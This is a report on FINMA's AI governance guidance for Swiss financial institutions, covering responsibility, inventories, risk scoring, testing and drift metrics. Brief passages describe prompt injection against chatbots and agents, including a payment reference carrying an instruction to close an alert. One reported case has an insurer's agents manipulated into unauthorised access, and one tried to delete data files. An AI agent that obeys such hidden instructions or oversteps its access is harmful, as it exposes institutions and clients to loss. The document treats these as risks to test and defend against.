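# FINMA's guidance on AI governance and risk management in Swiss finance

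## FINMA and the AI risks it has named since 2023

On 18 December 2024 the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) published Guidance 08/2024, a seven-page notice on how banks, insurers and asset managers govern artificial intelligence and manage its risks. FINMA uses guidance (*Aufsichtsmitteilung* in German) to report what its supervisors have found and what concerns them. This notice covers who is responsible for an AI application, how an institution keeps track of its applications, and how it tests and reviews them. Switzerland has no AI statute, so financial firms have to work out what the authorities expect of their AI from existing financial law and FINMA's interpretation of it. FINMA explains that interpretation mainly in Guidance 08/2024.

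FINMA is an independent authority. Its legal mandate, according to its annual report (*Jahresbericht 2025*), is to protect the clients of financial institutions and the proper functioning of the markets. It supervises banks and securities firms, insurers and insurance intermediaries, the fund industry, and market infrastructures such as stock exchanges. Its approach is technology-neutral, so the same rules apply to an activity whatever technology is used. For example, a bank has the same duties whether it bases a lending decision on a model's output or a clerk's advice. FINMA is also expanding its own use of AI to spot risks early and monitor market conduct.

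In financial supervision, operational risk is the risk of loss from failed or unsuitable procedures, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a payment system that goes down for a day or an employee who wires money to a fraudster. Model risk is the risk that a model's output is wrong, biased, unstable or impossible to explain. Banks faced model risk long before ChatGPT, in the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. AI makes it worse because the model learns its rules from data, so reviewers have no written rules to read. The two risks overlap, since a faulty model can easily cause an operational loss.

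### The four areas of the 2023 Risk Monitor

FINMA first set out its expectations on AI in November 2023, in its Risk Monitor, a yearly public report on the main risks to the institutions it supervises. AI was not among the nine principal risks in the report, but each edition also examines one trend that could affect the Swiss financial market over the long term, and FINMA chose AI for 2023. In that chapter, *Artificial intelligence in the Swiss financial market* (2023), FINMA wrote that most institutions were still experimenting, though some already had advanced applications. It saw particular challenges in four areas. In August 2024, the Swiss law firm VISCHER discussed how a bank or insurer could meet each of these challenges in practice, in its *Guidelines for using artificial intelligence in financial institutions (FINMA)* (2024).

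FINMA is concerned about governance and responsibility because institutions can base decisions on AI output or let an application carry out a decision by itself. If people also cannot see how the output was produced, it becomes harder to control the application and determine who is responsible for what it does. Errors may go unnoticed and responsibilities may become unclear, especially in complex company-wide processes where in-house expertise is limited. FINMA gave the example of ChatGPT, whose answers sound so convincing that users struggle to judge whether they are correct. FINMA expects institutions to define and implement clear roles, responsibilities and risk management processes. They cannot delegate responsibility for decisions to AI or third parties, and everyone involved needs sufficient expertise in AI.

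In VISCHER's view, the ban on delegation still lets AI make some decisions, because FINMA nowhere demanded that humans take every one. A bank may let AI make investment decisions as long as somebody from the department that normally makes them controls its use and takes full responsibility for the result. That person cannot shift the blame to the IT department or the supplier. VISCHER also thought that the problem went well beyond ChatGPT, since older predictive models, such as those that screen payments for money laundering, are often more important and their errors can do more damage. The demand for expertise looks harder to meet. A workshop on writing prompts is far from enough, since the board and the executive management must themselves be able to describe the institution's AI risks and decide which to accept. VISCHER found that the firms it advised often lacked this ability.

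The robustness and reliability of AI depend on the data and the model. AI learns from huge quantities of data, and unrepresentative data produce a poor model. FINMA added that AI applications optimise themselves and can develop in a wrong direction, which it called drift. Its example was that most AI algorithms for predicting Covid-19 failed, according to the *Harvard Business Review*, and were not reliable enough to run autonomously. FINMA also expected wider use of AI to increase outsourcing and cloud computing, and with them IT security risk. Institutions need to ensure that results are sufficiently accurate, robust and reliable, and that the data, models and results remain open to critical questioning.

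That account of drift fits only a model that keeps learning after launch. A model that nobody touches can also go wrong if circumstances change after its training. VISCHER described this problem and asked whether an institution would notice. For a model that flags suspicious payments, it suggested defining performance measures and checking them regularly. Two such measures are precision, the share of flagged payments that are suspicious, and recall, the share of suspicious payments that the model catches. A customer chatbot needs testing for misuse before launch and monitoring afterwards. A firewall does not stop prompt injection, an attack in which somebody gives the chatbot a command that makes it override its security rules. VISCHER also warned that staff should not ask a language model how likely its own answer is to be true, because the estimate will look confident but be extremely unreliable.

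FINMA's concerns about transparency and explicability cover two problems. The first is that complex models have so many parameters that it is often impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them on the result. An institution may then be unable to verify or explain decisions based on the model, and its auditors and FINMA may be unable to check them. The second is that customers who do not know a firm is using AI cannot fully assess their risks. FINMA gave the example of an insurer that uses AI to set tariffs and may be unable to explain the price to the customer. Institutions must ensure that results are explicable and that the use of AI is transparent, to a degree that depends on the recipient, the application's importance and its place in the process.

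VISCHER was most sceptical about explainability. It argued that a literal requirement to explain every result is "wishful thinking" for some applications, since nobody can fully say why a large language model produced one output and not another. It proposed a weaker test, under which a result is explainable if the institution can validate or justify it independently of the AI. Suppose a fraud model blocks a customer's payment. The bank can try very high and very low amounts and vary the other inputs to see which of them drive the blocking (a sensitivity analysis). If that fails, it can show that the circumstances would have justified the block anyway. VISCHER thought the bank needed to succeed at this sufficiently often, not for every payment. This seems a workable reading of FINMA's demand, but a justification found afterwards may have nothing to do with what the model did, so it can support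 a single decision and still leave a systematic fault undetected.

VISCHER also doubted that telling customers about AI achieves much. A client who learns that software scans payments for suspicious patterns will not understand how it works and cannot adjust to it. On VISCHER's reading, FINMA wants disclosure only where AI affects the client directly and significantly. A bank should therefore tell customers when a bot answers their enquiries without human help, but an adviser who polishes an email with AI need not mention it. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner goes further and demands transparency about every use of AI.

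The last area is non-discrimination, where FINMA expects firms to avoid unjustified discrimination. Many AI applications use personal data to assess individuals, and FINMA gave insurance tariffs and lending as examples. If the data contain too little about a group, the model may produce distorted results for its members, and a firm that bases its products on those results may discriminate unintentionally. FINMA pointed to the legal and reputational risks for the firm.

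The word "unjustified" matters because Swiss law, as VISCHER noted, has no general ban on discrimination between private parties. Customers have no right to a loan or to the same terms as others, and a duty of equal treatment exists only in narrow settings, such as the handling of client orders. VISCHER concluded that an institution may use AI to favour or disadvantage groups of people, provided that it has consciously decided to do so and has not left the matter to chance or to a skewed data set.

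FINMA called these statements "supervisory expectations", but it had not issued them as guidance or as a circular, which is where it explains how it applies financial market law. VISCHER therefore considered them less binding, and it could not tell what legal basis some of them had.

Guidance 08/2024 followed less than four months after VISCHER's article and settles part of this. It gave FINMA's observations a recognised form, though not that of a circular. The guidance is far more practical than the 2023 chapter and covers inventories, performance tests and independent review of models. Its approach to explainability is fairly close to VISCHER's, since FINMA looked at whether institutions understood what drives an application's results and how it behaves under different conditions. But the guidance does not list the decisions that AI may take alone. Swiss law also has no general ban on discrimination,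 and a supervisory notice cannot create one.

### Inspections, talks and a survey

FINMA had been collecting evidence for about a year before it published the guidance. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of FINMA's annual report for 2023, describes on-site inspections and supervisory talks that began in the fourth quarter of 2023. These involved institutions that use AI extensively or in areas that matter for supervision. In its ongoing supervision, FINMA also looked more closely at first applications of AI in asset management, transaction monitoring (the search for suspicious payments) and liquidity management (ensuring that an institution can pay what it owes on time).

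Most institutions told FINMA that they did not consider the risks fundamentally new. They saw AI as a technical evolution and dealt with it through their existing risk management. Many were experimenting in areas where the risks were limited, and few aimed at full automation. These are the institutions' own accounts, and institutions that use AI heavily are not representative of Swiss finance as a whole.

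Between the end of November 2024 and mid-January 2025, FINMA (2025) surveyed about 400 licensed institutions: banks and securities firms, insurers and insurance intermediaries, fund management companies, managers of collective assets, and financial market infrastructures. It published the results in April 2025. FINMA issued the guidance while the survey was still running, so the two are largely separate pieces of evidence.

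Around 50% of the institutions used AI or were developing their first applications, so the share already using AI may be lower. A further 25% intended to use it within three years. Respondents had on average about five applications in use and nine in development, so the number in use would nearly triple if all those in development went live. Larger companies tended to have more. FINMA counted 187 AI users, including 100 banks and securities firms and 75 insurers and insurance intermediaries. The remaining 12 were fund management companies, managers of collective assets and market infrastructures, too few to show much about how that part of the industry uses AI.

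Of the survey respondents that use AI, 91% also use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, such as the newer chatbots. Some summaries misreport this figure as the share of institutions that rely on outside providers, an easy mistake because FINMA next observed that dependence on large technology companies is increasing. FINMA gave no percentage for the use of outside providers. It reported that most institutions use external providers as well as their own developments, and that smaller ones often rely exclusively on applications built by others.

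About half of the institutions had an explicit AI strategy. Many applied their existing governance frameworks, mostly those for data protection, IT and cyber security, data management and enterprise risk management. The risks they prioritized most were data quality, data protection and explainability, and they were also paying more attention to data security, incorrect results and outsourcing. The concerns FINMA reported do not include discrimination, one of its four areas in 2023. FINMA recommended that institutions contact it in good time if they plan to use AI in critical processes or to calculate regulatory parameters, the figures that supervision depends on.

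### AI in the later Risk Monitors

In November 2025, FINMA (2025) reported that the risk landscape had intensified further, but it still did not list AI separately among its nine principal risks. FINMA's *Risikomonitor 2025* (2025) defines principal risks by the damage they could do and how likely they are to occur within up to three years. The 2024 edition drew attention to outsourcing, which matters for AI because many institutions buy their AI applications.

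FINMA published the 2026 edition on 2 December 2026 and cut the list to eight risks. Eastmoney's *瑞士金融监管局警示自主人工智能给金融业带来新风险* (2026) lists them as real estate and mortgages, other credit, liquidity and funding, money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions, outsourcing, cyberattacks, and information and communication technology. FINMA expects other credit, cyberattack and sanctions risks to grow over the next three years. AI again has no entry, though it was one of the main subjects of the day. Marianne Bourgoz, the member of FINMA's executive board in charge of integrated risk expertise, explained that FINMA supervises the risks that arise from the use of a technology, not technology for its own sake, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rregullatori financiar zviceran paralajmëron për kërcënimet kibernetike nga inteligjenca artificiale*. By that reasoning, AI belongs under several of the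 eight headings.

The 2026 warnings cover both an institution's own AI, which is the subject of Guidance 08/2024, and AI used by others. For institutions' own AI, the new concern is AI agents, which carry out tasks in other systems with little human involvement. Bourgoz warned in Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) that agents could in future have access to sensitive data, applications and business processes, which gives attackers new ways in. One of these is prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. This is more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot that only answers questions, because the agent can act on the instructions.

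Moneycab's *Finma erwartet steigende Risiken aus Cyberangriffen und Sanktionen* (2026) reports that FINMA expects institutions to assess and monitor these risks before they deploy agents and while they run them. Bourgoz added that an institution should not adopt AI faster than it learns to manage the risks. FINMA had already written in 2023 about applications that carry out decisions autonomously. The same principle now extends to agents, which can move through a bank's systems.

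Shared providers are a harder risk to manage because an institution can handle its own contracts well and still be exposed. If many banks use the same cloud, IT and AI services, an incident at one important provider can hit several of them at once. Stefan Walter, FINMA's director, called this concentration critical in Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026). An institution stays responsible for what it outsources, and FINMA wants it to know its dependencies, monitor its providers and prepare for disruption. Even a bank that does all this can't reduce the concentration on its own.

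Attackers also use AI. Bourgoz told the press that they already use it to write convincing phishing emails, find weaknesses faster and tailor their malware, and that autonomous systems can increasingly automate whole stages of an attack. This leaves institutions less time to react. Inside IT reported that FINMA has also observed the newest AI models finding vulnerabilities in institutions' IT systems much faster than before, and that institutions now need far more patches to close them. Small institutions suffer incidents much more often, which Anadolu Agency, citing FINMA's observations, attributes to poorly defined responsibilities, informal procedures and insufficient protection.

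The figures on attacks are less clear than the warnings. In August 2026 FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, spoke of an increase of a third across all supervised institutions, as quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss financial regulator warns over rising cyber attacks and AI risks*. But in December FINMA reported that the number of successful or partly successful attacks was still high but slightly lower than the year before. Amstad may have included unsuccessful attempts or used a different period. The December figure shows no surge in successful attacks so far, and FINMA bases its warnings more on the speed of attacks and on how late institutions notice them. Moneycab reported that in several incidents the institution learned of the attack only from business partners or customers.

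Earlier in 2026, a FINMA spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk* that the "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, would be a systemic risk. With such access, attackers could use AI to exploit previously unknown flaws in virtually all existing software at once.

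In Guidance 02/2026, FINMA reported a steady rise in digital fraud since the end of 2022, which it attributed partly to AI and deepfakes, and warned that criminals use AI to get past identity checks. The figure in Finance Magnates' *42% of Swiss Financial Firms Have No Digital Fraud Policy, FINMA Finds* (2026) represents eight of the 19 institutions FINMA surveyed, so it may not hold for Swiss financial firms in general.

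The 2026 Risk Monitor also warns of a purely financial risk. Building AI infrastructure takes enormous amounts of capital, and technology companies are borrowing more to pay for it. They sell some of that debt on the Swiss market as bonds in Swiss francs. Bourgoz advised institutions to monitor their direct and indirect exposure to the AI sector. An insurer can be exposed through its bond portfolio even if it doesn't use AI.

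## Responsibility, inventories and risk classification

FINMA's Guidance 08/2024, *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024), opens with a general expectation that institutions using AI should actively consider how it changes their risk profile and adapt their governance, risk management and controls. The rest mostly reports FINMA's findings. In each area, FINMA describes weaknesses it observed, usually at only some institutions, and then lists what its supervisors checked for in talks and inspections.

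Summaries often blur this difference. datenrecht.ch (2024), a Swiss site on data law, lists what FINMA assessed under the heading "Expectations". MLL News' *FINMA Guidance 08/2024 Governance and Risk Management when using Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's newsletter, describes the governance items as measures that "should be implemented" and leaves out a condition that FINMA attached to them. FINMA did not write that every institution needs every item. Still, these readings are partly justified, because an institution that lacks what inspectors look for can expect questions, and FINMA later wrote that the guidance contained its expectations as well as its insights.

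How much an institution has to do depends partly on its size, complexity, structure and risk profile, and partly on how material its AI applications are and how likely their risks are to occur. A small asset manager that lets AI pick investments for all its clients may therefore need firmer controls on that application than a large bank needs on a tool that translates routine staff notices.

### Who answers for an AI application

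FINMA observed that institutions concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to model risk. One likely reason is that data protection already had its own staff and procedures when AI arrived. Model risk needs different checks, because a bank can handle all the customer data in its credit model lawfully and still turn away good borrowers if the model is wrong. FINMA's later summary of its 2024–25 survey suggests a somewhat wider view, since institutions also identified risks related to model correctness, ethics and bias, though an institution that identifies a risk may not control it well.

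The second weakness was that institutions often develop AI in several departments at once. An insurer's claims department may build one model while marketing builds another, each with its own view of how much testing is enough. FINMA found that this makes it hard to apply consistent standards, cover all the relevant risks and assign clear responsibility to people with the right skills and experience.

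datenrecht.ch describes the problem in terms of the "lines" into which banks usually divide risk control. The first line is the business units that take the risks, and the second is the risk and compliance functions that check them. In its view the first line drives the adoption of AI, sometimes understands only what the technology could be used for, and sometimes not even that. The organisation's understanding and internal structures then develop much more slowly than the technology. The site admits that it is blunter than FINMA. Still, FINMA (2024) said in its press release on the guidance that most institutions were still building their governance and risk management structures.

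Where an institution had many AI applications or significant ones, FINMA assessed whether it had AI governance in place, including:

- a central inventory of applications, with a risk classification and the measures that result from it
- defined responsibilities and accountabilities for developing, implementing, monitoring and using AI
- requirements for testing models, with system controls to support them
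- documentation standards
- broad training measures

MLL News leaves out the condition "many or significant". This condition exempts a firm with a few trivial tools, but a firm with a single application can still meet it if that application is important enough.

The responsibilities cover four stages because different people often handle each one. In a bank, a data team might build a credit model, IT install it, the lending department use it and risk control monitor it. If bad loans increase, each group can blame another unless the bank has already decided who watches the error rate and who may switch the model off. FINMA does not mention an AI committee or a chief AI officer, so an institution can presumably give these tasks to existing staff. The training needs to be broad because almost any employee can now use generative AI.

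### AI from outside suppliers

FINMA observed that institutions sometimes had difficulty finding out whether applications or services they bought contained AI, which data and methods these used, and whether anybody had examined them with sufficient care. For example, an update to customer service software that a bank has used for years might add a language model that drafts replies. The bank would then be using AI without having decided to, and perhaps without knowing it. datenrecht.ch describes blind trust in the quality of purchased services and a lack of choice in a concentrated market. It adds that institutions underestimate how much work they need to do themselves to audit and monitor what they buy.

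For outsourcing, FINMA assessed whether institutions had introduced additional tests and controls, agreed contract clauses on responsibilities and liability, and made sure the provider had the necessary skills and experience. The tests are necessary because a provider's good results may not hold for a particular client. A chatbot that performs well on English questions may do worse with a Swiss bank's customers, who write in German, French and Italian.

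The contract with the supplier should settle who corrects an error, who reports it to whom and who pays. *FINMA's expectations in terms of governance and risk management*, a commentary from the CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking law, suggests clauses that let the institution report faulty data to the supplier and ensure that the supplier corrects them. This seems sensible, though a small bank will probably struggle to negotiate special terms with a large technology company.

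Under FINMA's *Outsourcing* (2017), its circular for banks and insurers, an institution that outsources a function stays accountable to FINMA as if it performed the function itself. Otherwise a bank could get rid of its duties by signing a contract with a company that FINMA may not supervise. A bank can recover money through a liability clause after a failure, but it still has to answer to FINMA for the failure. The circular also requires the institution to check the provider's professional capabilities and its financial and human resources, and to name an internal unit that monitors the provider. The institution, its audit firm and FINMA must have the contractual right to inspect all information about the outsourced function.

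Buying software is not always outsourcing. FINMA's outsourcing circular applies when a provider independently and continuously performs all or part of a function that is significant for compliance with financial market law, so a program that a bank buys and runs itself may fall outside it. FINMA's remarks about unrecognised AI cover purchased applications and services in general, but it lists the additional tests, clauses and skills only for outsourcing. A careful buyer would ask much the same questions in both cases, because a faulty model does the same damage wherever it runs.

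### What belongs in the inventory

An AI inventory is an institution's central list of the AI applications it uses or develops. Without one, an institution cannot sort its applications by risk or notice when nobody is responsible for one of them. FINMA assessed whether institutions had an inventory and whether it was complete, and many found it difficult to make theirs complete.

One cause was that some institutions defined AI narrowly to concentrate on risks they believed were larger or newer. If a bank counts only generative AI, for example, its inventory will include a tool that polishes emails but omit an older model that screens payments for fraud. FINMA objected that traditional applications can present similar risks and that institutions must address the same risks in the same way. It therefore assessed whether the definition was broad enough.

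The other cause was that AI use is spread across the organisation and anyone can now use generative AI. An employee can paste a client's letter into a browser chatbot without asking anyone. The institution signs no contract and starts no project, so its usual ways of noticing new software fail. FINMA does not explain how to find such uses. A bank could regularly ask its departments about their AI use, search its network traffic for known AI services, or offer an approved chatbot so that staff have less reason to look elsewhere, but it would still miss employees who use a private phone.

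FINMA also does not specify what an entry in the AI inventory should contain, apart from the risk classification and the resulting measures. The outsourcing circular offers a possible model. It requires an up-to-date inventory of outsourced functions that describes each function and lists the provider, any subcontractors, the recipient of the service and the responsible internal unit. An AI service that performs a significant function for a bank belongs in both the AI inventory and the outsourcing inventory.

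FINMA refers to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the definition of an AI system. OECD members approved a revised version in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it the following March. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

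A bank might use a credit model that it built twenty years ago with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The bank's analysts ran the method on several thousand old loans to calculate a weight for each borrower characteristic, such as income or missed payments. The model uses these weights to calculate each new applicant's probability of default. It runs on a machine, has an objective and produces a prediction that influences who gets a loan.

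The word "infers" is the hardest part of the definition to apply to this model. The weights came from data rather than a lending officer's judgement, and the OECD counts machine learning among the techniques that the term AI typically covers. One could still argue that the model does not infer, because it only does arithmetic once the bank has fixed the weights. The model has little autonomy and does not adapt after launch, but neither fact excludes it, since the definition allows both to vary. Leaving it out of the inventory would be hard to justify.

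It is less clear whether a scorecard counts as AI if a committee set its points by hand. The OECD also mentions knowledge-based approaches, which use expertise that people have written down, but if every such formula counted, many spreadsheets would be AI. CDBF notes that institutions find it hard to define AI without specific Swiss legislation, and suggests drawing on the EU's AI Act. For FINMA's purpose, the risk matters more than the exact definition. A bank that leaves its credit model out of the inventory because the model is old may end up checking its chatbot more carefully than the model that decides its loans.

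### Sorting applications by risk

A broad definition of AI produces a long inventory, which may include spam filters and translation tools, so the institution needs a way to decide which applications deserve attention. FINMA considers that the risk depends on how complex, adaptive and autonomous an application is, where the institution uses it and how closely it is tied into other processes, and does not regard AI as high-risk in itself. It observed that not all institutions had consistent criteria for identifying the applications that need special attention.

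It offers two sets of factors, neither of them exhaustive. The first concerns materiality, or how much an application matters:

- its significance for compliance with financial market law
- its financial impact on the company
- legal and reputational risks
- the relevance of the product for the company
- the number of clients or investors affected, and whether they are retail or institutional
- the importance of the product for them
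- the consequences of errors or failure

The second set concerns the probability that the risks will occur:

- complexity, including how explainable and predictable the application is
- the type and amount of data, for example unstructured or personal data
- unsuitable development or monitoring processes
- the degree of autonomy and process integration
- dynamics, such as short intervals between recalibrations
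- links between several models
- the potential for attacks or failures, which outsourcing can increase

Institutions should define their own classification criteria; FINMA prescribes no scale or formula. It says only that risks tend to be higher where AI is used to comply with supervisory law or to perform critical functions, or where its results strongly affect customers or employees.

Purely as an illustration, suppose a bank rates materiality and probability from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. Its first application summarises internal meetings. A mistake in the notes rarely does much harm, so materiality is 1. Language models make mistakes, and conversations are unstructured data, so probability is 2.

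The second application is an AI agent in the bank's anti-money-laundering department. The bank's monitoring system creates an alert for each unusual payment. An analyst used to examine every alert and either close it as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Now the agent reads the alert, looks up the client's file and past payments, and closes the alert if it finds a harmless explanation. Nobody reviews the closures. Materiality is 3, because the bank relies on the agent to meet a legal duty and a missed case could be serious. Probability is also 3, because the agent acts autonomously and has access to several systems. EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026) reports that FINMA has warned that AI systems may miss money laundering and is examining when a person should review what autonomous AI does.

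If an analyst reviews each closure before it takes effect, the bank may lower the probability to 2. Materiality stays at 3 because a missed case would do as much harm as before.

| Application | Materiality | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alert-closing agent, no review | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Alert-closing agent, human review of each closure | 3 | 2 | 6 |

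The ranking is plausible, but the scores are less precise than they look. An application with high materiality and a low probability of failure scores 3 × 1 = 3, the same as a trivial one that often fails, though the bank should probably worry much more about the first. The order can also depend on how the bank numbers its levels. On this scale, the first application ranks below one that is medium on both measures, which scores 4. If the bank numbers the levels 1, 2 and 5, the first application scores 5 and ranks higher. Each institution also sets its own criteria, so a 6 at one bank is not readily comparable with a 6 at another.

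The score also doesn't show whether the human review works. The agent might, for example, wrongly close five of the 100 alerts in a year that concern real money laundering. A careful analyst might catch four of those errors, while one who has to approve hundreds of closures a day, each with a convincing explanation, might catch none. The bank records a 6 in both cases. It may not discover the difference for years, because a money launderer won't report a wrongly closed alert the way a customer would report a wrongly blocked payment.

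The meeting summariser's score holds for only one use. If advisers start using it to record what they recommended to clients, its errors could affect the bank's compliance and its position in a dispute. A materiality of 1 would then be too low, even though the software is the same. It seems safer to classify each use of a tool than the tool itself.

Agents make risk classification harder, although FINMA's list already includes the relevant factors. An agent's autonomy depends largely on the permissions the bank gives it. An agent that may only recommend closing an alert becomes far riskier when somebody allows it to close alerts itself, which may only take a change of settings. A classification that the bank reviews once a year could be out of date within a day, so the bank should reclassify an agent whenever its permissions change.

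Process integration can make it unclear what counts as one application. The alert-closing agent reads client files, searches payments and changes the status of cases, and the bank might later let it write to clients as well. If the inventory lists these functions as separate tools, each may look fairly harmless. The danger comes from combining them, because the agent can misread a file and act on the mistake in another system before anybody sees it.

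Links between models are the hardest of the three to rate. The agent receives only the payments that the monitoring system flags, so it cannot catch what that system misses. The bank might add a second AI model to check the agent's closures. If each model missed one real case in ten, and they erred independently, both would miss only one in a hundred. But two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes. The second would then add little protection, and the bank would not detect the problem by scoring each model separately.

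## Data, testing, explanation and independent review

A bank that rates its alert-closing agent as high risk still has to find out whether the agent works. It has to examine the data behind the agent, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards, and people other than the developers need to be able to check all of this. FINMA found weaknesses in all of these areas.

### Data quality

Some institutions had defined no requirements or controls for the quality of the data in their AI applications. FINMA considers data quality often more important than the choice of model, because AI applications often learn from data without human intervention. A model trained on faulty records learns the faults as rules, without a programmer writing each rule who might notice that it makes no sense. A more powerful model may just reproduce the faults more exactly.

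Suppose the bank trains its agent on analysts' old decisions. If the analysts usually closed alerts about long-standing clients without much checking, the records show these clients as harmless, and the agent learns to close their alerts too. FINMA warns that historical data may contain such a bias and carry it into future forecasts. This bias can also reinforce itself, because the agent's closures enter the records as more harmless cases, and the next version learns from them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, described this loop in a consultation report of June 2026.

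Correct data can still be misleading if they no longer represent the cases at hand. For example, if a bank took over a competitor with many foreign clients after collecting its data, it would be training its agent on a clientele that no longer matches its own.

Institutions that buy an application often can neither see nor influence its data. The data may not suit the institution or the task, and FINMA sees a greater risk that the institution unknowingly uses deliberately manipulated data. Where a buyer cannot see the data, the FSB suggests assessing the provider's data governance and quality controls. This assessment still relies largely on what the provider discloses, so the buyer's own tests matter more.

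Institutions also analyse more texts and images than before, and the quality of this data is harder to judge. A bank can automatically check a column of payment amounts for gaps and impossible values, but it has no similarly simple way to detect that an adviser's note about a client is out of date. The law firm Oberson Abels, in *FINMA Guidance 08/2024* (2024), read this part of the guidance as implicit scepticism towards large language models and wondered whether regulatory limits might follow. FINMA wrote only that the quality of unstructured data can be difficult to assess, and it announced no limits.

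FINMA assessed whether institutions' internal rules ensure that data are complete, correct and available, that their integrity is intact, and that access is secure. Availability is easy to overlook, but an agent that cannot open the client file when it decides about an alert is working with incomplete data, even if the file itself is complete and correct.

### Tests and the choice of indicator

At some institutions FINMA saw weaknesses in the choice of performance indicators, in the tests and in ongoing monitoring. It assessed whether institutions schedule tests of data quality and of the application itself, covering accuracy, robustness, stability and, if necessary, bias. Testing before launch, after changes and during use becomes more important the more essential and complex the application is, and the less the institution knows about its workings or data. FINMA gives these examples of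 tests:

- **Backtesting:** the bank runs the application on past cases and compares the results with the known outcomes.
- **Out-of-sample testing:** the bank uses cases that the developers kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen.
- **Sensitivity analysis:** the bank varies the inputs to see which ones change the result.
- **Stress testing:** the bank simulates extreme conditions, such as a sudden tripling of payments to a country in crisis.
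- **Adversarial testing:** the bank enters wrong or misleading data, for example a payment reference that contains an instruction to close the alert.
- **Benchmark models:** the bank compares the application with another, possibly simpler model, such as a short list of fixed rules.

Adversarial tests have exposed serious faults in AI agents. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports a case from the FSB's October 2026 final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A backtest on ordinary cases would probably have missed these faults.

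FINMA also mentions tests of repeatability, which matter especially for language models. These models pick each next word partly at random, so the answer can vary even if the input doesn't, according to *Managing explanations*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements. The bank could test this by submitting the same alert 20 times. If the agent closes it 14 times and passes it on six times, one correct answer in a backtest is weak evidence that the agent handles that alert reliably.

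It can be hard to find correct answers to test generative AI against. A chatbot can answer a question about pensions well in many ways, whereas a fraud detection system can be checked against whether a payment was fraudulent. FINMA assessed whether subject experts had provided test questions and set out beforehand what they expected of the answers.

FINMA also assessed whether institutions had defined their performance indicators in advance. In a hypothetical example of why this matters, the bank runs the alert-closing agent on 10,000 past alerts, 200 of which were truly suspicious.

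| | Suspicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes the alert | 10 | 6,990 | 7,000 |
| Agent passes it on | 190 | 2,810 | 3,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The agent closes ten of the 200 suspicious alerts, so it misses 5% of them. It is right in 6,990 + 190 = 7,180 of the 10,000 cases, an accuracy of 71.8%. A program that closes every alert would be 98% accurate, because 9,800 of the alerts are harmless, but it would miss every suspicious case. A bank that judged only by accuracy would choose that program over the agent. Misses alone are also a poor measure, because a program that closes nothing would score best and save no work.

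The bank therefore needs a limit on misses as well as a target for the work saved. It should set both before the test, since a project team that has seen the results can usually find a figure that makes its application look good.

The 5% is also uncertain. With only 200 suspicious alerts in the test, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. Moreover, a bank knows that an alert was suspicious only if somebody found out. A case that an analyst wrongly closed years ago counts as harmless in the test, so an agent that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

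### Monitoring after launch

Once the agent is in use and nobody reviews the alerts it closes, the bank no longer has correct answers to check its decisions against. FINMA assessed whether institutions had defined thresholds or other methods to ensure that outputs remain correct, and it suggests sampling, backtesting, predefined test cases and benchmarking. A threshold is a value at which somebody has to investigate or intervene. The agent closed 70% of the test alerts, so the bank might investigate any month in which the agent closes more than 80% or less than 60%.

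Random sampling works poorly for rare errors. Suppose the agent again closes 7,000 alerts, ten of them wrongly. An analyst who rechecks 100 random closures has about a 13% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the analyst would have to recheck about 1,800. The bank would probably learn more by focusing on closures with large amounts or unusual destinations, and by regularly giving the agent test cases that it should escalate.

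Data drift is a change in the input data that can make a model unreliable. FINMA assessed whether institutions monitor their input data for it, but names no particular measure. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each group when the bank developed the model with the share now:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the old share of group i, aᵢ is the new share and ln is the natural logarithm. In credit scoring, the groups are often bands of risk. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) uses ten bands, each holding 10% of the original applicants.

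Suppose 50% of the bank's alerts used to concern domestic payments, 30% payments to the rest of Europe and 20% payments elsewhere. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Payments | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 × ln(0.60) ≈ 0.102 |
| Rest of Europe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(2) ≈ 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | ≈ 0.24 |

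No contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Growth in one group therefore cannot cancel out a decline in another. If the bank has set a limit of 0.20, it now has to investigate.

That limit is only an illustration. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) treats values above 0.25 as meaningful drift, and by that standard the bank would do nothing. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that such limits come from experience, not from a statistical test, and warns that very small groups can dominate the index and cause false alarms. A group that grows from 0.1% to 5.1% of all alerts adds about 0.20 to the index, while one that grows from 40% to 45% adds less than 0.01.

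The index also does not show why a change occurred, and it misses some changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a debt-collection model whose inputs may look stable while inflation makes it harder for borrowers to pay. Similarly, if money launderers adopt a new method but send as many payments to each region as before, the bank's index stays at zero.

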